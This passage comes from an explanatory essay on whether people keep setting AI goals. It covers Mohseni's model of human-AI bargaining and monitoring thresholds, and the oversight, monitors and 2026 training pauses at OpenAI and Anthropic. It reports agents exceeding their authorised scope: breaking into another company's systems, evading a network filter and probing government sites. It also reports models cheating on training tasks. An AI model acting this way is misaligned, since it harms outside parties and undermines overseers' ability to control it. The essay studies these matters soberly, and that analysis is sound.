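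That much damage is plausible. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, people trust supervised AI partly because they believe a human can prevent bad outcomes, consider individual circumstances and be persuaded to change a decision. A director who approves everything does none of this, and customers who found out would have reason to feel cheated. In a study by Wuttke and colleagues, participants who read that the government couldn't manage without its AI trusted that government less than one that used no AI.

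Catching hollow boards is harder. Outsiders can count directors and read their minutes, but a board that reads the papers and agrees with a good AI looks much like one that never reads them. Inspectors could slip a flawed plan into the board's papers and see whether anyone objects. American investigators tested airport security this way in 2015 and got mock explosives or banned weapons past the screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, though the checkpoints looked as strict as ever. Directors would probably dislike such tests, but a company that wanted to prove its board was paying attention could volunteer for them.

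The condition also shows why voters' consent may support real control better than customers' trust does. Opposition politicians and journalists want to expose a government that has stopped governing, and they have time to look. Few people are paid to investigate whether a freight company's directors disagree with their software.

### Rivals who don't need the trust

The $8 million value of trust assumes that the people who trust the company also choose the carrier. If a hospital buys freight on price alone, a carrier with no board can undercut one that spends $7.7 million a year on its board. If foreign carriers without boards take half of the company's business and the value of trust falls in proportion, it drops to $4 million, and a board that used to pay for itself loses money.

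Legal permission holds up better when it depends on where a company sells rather than where it is based. California's rule on firing protects workers in California whoever employs them. The EU's AI Act likewise applies its human oversight requirements for high-risk systems to foreign suppliers who sell there. A rival can avoid such rules only by giving up the market, which a trucking company will rarely do but a small software firm might.

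Rules about directors are easier to avoid because they depend on where a company incorporates. In 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package, Tesla's shareholders voted to reincorporate the company in Texas. No American state currently allows an ordinary company to register with an AI as its director. But if one did and the saving were large, other states would be under pressure to do the same.

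Governments have the least protection in a war. Citizens' consent helps a state raise money and soldiers, but an enemy won't hold back just because an elected cabinet chose the war's aims. If AI also replaces the soldiers, the state needs less of that consent to fight.

### When nobody needs people's cooperation

Trust is valuable only because the people who give it can withhold something, such as custom, labour, taxes or obedience. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models what happens as they have less to withhold. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. In the model, people and an AI bargain over how to share one unit of resources, and the AI doesn't care about people for their own sake.

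Let θ be the fraction of its output that the AI could produce without people. Cooperation then adds only 1 − θ, so the AI will give people at most that share. People need some share of the resources, x, to live as well as they did before AI. If we leave aside the minimum share that keeps people working, a bargain that satisfies both sides exists only if

θ < 1 − x.

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a fifth of them to produce as much as before. If the AI would lose half its output without people, it can give them up to half of the resources without ending up worse off, so both sides can gain. If it would lose a tenth, it would give at most a tenth, which is less than the fifth people need. If it would lose nothing (θ = 1), human cooperation has no value to it. Whether both sides can gain doesn't depend on the AI's overall power. A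 system a thousand times more capable but just as dependent on people would still give up to the same share, although one with more bargaining power could give less.

People also have leverage from the damage they can do if bargaining fails. Once the AI is fully independent, they would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of what it could produce. That becomes harder as its output grows.

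The argument for human goal-setting usually assumes that AI serves its owners. Mohseni's model still applies in that case, but the powerful party is the people who control the AI, and the question is how much they care about everyone else. They would stop needing some people's trust sooner than others'. A freight company without drivers has no drivers to reassure, and none for the California rule on firing to cover. From January 2027, a California employer that replaces its drivers with machines in a mass layoff must put the words "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of its notice, but it won't need anyone's consent. Companies would still need their customers' trust for as long as those customers had money to spend.

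Mohseni assumes, without deriving it, that AI becomes less dependent on people as it becomes more capable. That dependence might not end if new kinds of human work keep appearing, as some economists expect. The end of mutualism also doesn't have to hurt anyone. An AI that can get all it wants without touching what people own might leave them alone, though Mohseni expects it to compete with them for land and energy if its goals have no limit.

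Competition also limits what any one group can demand. In the model, if the AI can get what it needs from several identical groups of people, they undercut each other until none gains anything. Countries competing to register AI-run companies would be in that position, so a demand for a real human board is worth most when the countries that matter make it together.

Laws could keep human boards in place after customers and workers have stopped mattering, but only if someone enforces them. Mohseni gives a condition much like the one for hollow boards. If faithful AI systems leave a fifth of their resources to people, unfaithful ones will spread unless the chance of catching them, multiplied by the share of their resources that monitors confiscate, is more than a fifth. Catching 30% of them and confiscating half their resources would not be enough, because the product is only 15%. If the monitors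 are themselves AI systems from the same population, detection gets worse as the unfaithful ones spread.

Mohseni therefore recommends making binding commitments while people can still stop the transition, since a promise made later would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. A legislature could pass a law today dissolving any company whose human directors can't show that they decide its goals. Whether the freight company's board survived after the market stopped needing it would then depend on who carried out the court's orders.

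## Have the AI laboratories kept goal-setting in human hands?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, face the same choice as the imaginary freight company. They probably hand more of their own work to AI than any other large companies do, and they compete hard to release the better model. In the summer of 2026 both were preparing to sell shares to the public. If competition quickly pushes people out of goal-setting, it should happen early at these companies.

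The laboratories are an imperfect test because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves and covers a short time. Both laboratories use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, but OpenAI's agents only began working more hours than its researchers around June 2026.

### Who chooses the research?

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". The system can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), the company said that "people still set our research priorities", judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

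OpenAI's data partly support this. By mid-August its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its researchers worked. But among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those the agents completed successfully over the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. Those interventions guided how the tasks were carried out, though. The share of tasks that need them will probably fall as agents improve, and even if it reached zero, people could still be choosing every task.

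OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into kinds of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced. This is weak evidence that people do the planning, because a short piece of text can decide what the rest of the work will be. If an agent recommends a research direction in 100 words and then writes 100,000 words of code to pursue it, planning is about 0.1% of its output, even if the recommendation decided the direction.

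Anthropic published a more direct measure on 17 September. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index rates research work on a scale that Epoch AI developed, which includes these levels:

- AL0: AI plays no part.
- AL3: AI does large portions of a task under close human direction.
- AL4: AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic describes this as Claude "leading" the work.
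- AL5: AI finds the problem, decides what work it needs, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use without any person.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting figure as 1% in March. AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of the work reached AL5.

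Execution has therefore moved to AI very fast, but a person still writes the high-level prompt at AL4. On this scale, Claude could lead all of Anthropic's research while people chose every question, though the index can't show how they chose. A researcher who asks Claude what to try next and then approves its suggestion would presumably still count as the one giving the instruction. She would have formal authority over the project, but Claude might have most of the real authority. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages and noted that its own models did the rating.

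Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a similar division by seniority among the company's staff. New staff fix faults that others have identified, experienced staff are given a goal and design the approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks it is on a path where people keep control of direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more.

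Staff who direct AI agents can't read everything the agents produce. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian news report, covers a study that Anthropic published in October. By August, the agents that staff directed were running for six times as many hours as the staff worked. In some teams, reading all of the agents' output could have taken more than half the working week. Employees told the company that checking results and coordinating work were becoming real limits.

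The same study found that beginners fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in January 2025 to 9% in June 2026, as the company came to value independence and judgement more. Anthropic was growing and reorganising at the time, so AI may not be the only cause. But if senior staff learn judgement on the job, like the freight company's directors, the company is training fewer of the people who will later set its goals.

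People see even less of what the agents do from minute to minute. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automatic monitor screened more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 in all. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passed about 50 of them to people. Reviewing 50 cases a week is little work, but whether it is enough depends on how many serious cases the monitors miss, and the published totals don't show that.

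### What an outside check found

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks looking at Anthropic's research from the inside. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant. It also saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

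METR also estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. So a company can keep people in charge of its research and still speed up a great deal. Nobody knows whether it would have sped up more without people in charge, because no comparable laboratory has tried working that way.

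Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could state its main conclusions freely. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. Competition therefore makes it harder for outsiders to verify who is in charge, even when a company invites them in.

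### Decisions to stop

A large training run uses a great deal of computing power, so starting or stopping one is a major decision about how to allocate it. People at both laboratories stopped or delayed several runs in 2026, while the two companies were competing with each other.

Most of these decisions concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The argument that people can keep setting goals cheaply depends on AI carrying out those goals faithfully. That can't be taken for granted, because in 2026 AI agents repeatedly went beyond the scope people had assigned them.

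| Decision | Main trigger | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training tasks, April | Faulty tasks and cheating by models outpaced its ability to fix them | About a month |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, summer | Its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company | Two weeks |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned run | New safety and security requirements after the break-in | Until 28 August |
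| Anthropic pauses its riskier training tasks, summer | Its models took unauthorised actions on outside systems during tests | Several weeks, longer for some tasks |
| OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models, September | An agent got round a network filter | Until OpenAI trusts its added safeguards |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | It dropped the planned October release |

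The April freeze is the clearest case of people losing control of a process and regaining it. Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A person had to rule on each task that the automatic checks flagged, and reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms, much as Aghion and Tirole's overloaded boss approves poor projects. Managers stopped all changes and rebuilt the system, though they could have saved time by dropping the human reviews, and they found problems in more than 10% of the tasks.

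In the same month, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Managers set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its old work, and most teams had met them by early summer. The company chose safety at the expense of growth before the incidents that led to the summer pause.

OpenAI's summer pauses came after the break-in, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also sets out a rule for later alarms. If a monitor finds that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the software alerts the safety, security and research teams. The teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

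OpenAI's September decisions went further. It paused training of its top models, which the Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, attributed to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training evaded a filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. A few days later Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

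These are strong signs that people at the laboratories still hold the power to halt major projects. But except for Anthropic's spring measures, they mostly used that power after something had gone wrong. Many of the stops were also narrow. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued during OpenAI's summer pause.

### What the stops cost

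OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra, the model before the one it later shelved. Neither company's account includes a figure for lost revenue or customers.

OpenAI's figures on computing power are more informative. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra because the model might be dangerously good at hacking. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers quickly found other uses for the freed computing power, and use by other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

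This resembles the freight company's AI working on something else while it waits for the board, since most of the machines kept running. But OpenAI probably lost more than 2% of its progress to the restrictions, because its researchers had presumably put the most valuable work on Astra, and the work they did instead was probably worth less.

The effect on the race was probably small too. With the range of leads that Greenblatt assumed, stopping everything for two weeks would cut a laboratory's chance of being ahead from 50% to about 42%. If its rival also stops for two weeks, the chance returns to 50%. OpenAI and Anthropic paused at around the same time, and neither stopped everything. METR found that Anthropic also finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

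The two companies didn't coordinate their pauses. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI was pausing, days after Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its training for several weeks. Anthropic's two statements are compatible, because its pause covered only the riskier tasks. But each company was choosing its speed without fully knowing what the other was doing.

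A pause can also benefit a laboratory. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without one. Several senior people had recently left, including the head of safety systems. Skilled researchers are still scarce, so their trust is worth money to a laboratory, at least until AI can replace them.

Much of the cost in 2026 came from AI that didn't stay within its limits, and little of it came from people setting the goals. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A laboratory would need that monitoring even if an AI set its goals, unless it was willing to let agents break into other companies. If the agents had been reliable, OpenAI's leaders could have kept choosing research priorities without stopping any training.

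### Why the laboratories don't want to stop alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections that more capable models require, once included a pledge to pause training if a model became too capable for the company to control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew this pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

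A company with a long lead has time to wait for better safeguards. But if two laboratories are level and both follow the new rule, neither pauses, however worried they are. The earlier pledge was a decision about goals that people made in advance, and keeping it would have hurt a company most in a close race. The same people, or their successors, later changed it.

In June Anthropic explained its reasoning at more length, arguing that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change who was in the lead. It called for a worldwide way to slow or pause development that others could verify, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In its August account of the pauses, Anthropic wrote that a single company can put safety ahead of speed by itself, but only governments and companies acting together can prevent a race to the bottom. It wanted a "lawful, verifiable,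 effective mechanism" for this joint pacing. "Lawful" probably refers to the competition-law problem that Critch raised.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for government regulation and a broader slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, but the replies collected in Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* show that supporters and critics agreed little on the means. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia thought companies would pace themselves safely. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted laboratories to rely on independent evaluators, and President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

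These calls suggest that the people running the laboratories believe they would lose a lot by stopping alone. The calls are weaker evidence of how much a laboratory would actually lose, because a company that wants to keep going has good reason to say that stopping would achieve nothing. Both companies have also stopped some work alone for weeks at a time, and neither suffered a visible disaster. A laboratory may be able to pause part of its work briefly but not halt indefinitely, and no leading laboratory has tried a long halt. Freedman expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check whether a model is aligned.

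While Amodei was calling for a slowdown, METR found that his company had roughly doubled its pace. In a comment quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR said Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own scaling policy. McCandlish replied to METR's findings by promising a report on where the company stood against that policy, along with new safety measures. What Anthropic's leaders do about the threshold would test their control better than the summer pauses did, because this time no break-in has forced them to decide whether to slow down, and doing so would mean giving up the faster pace.
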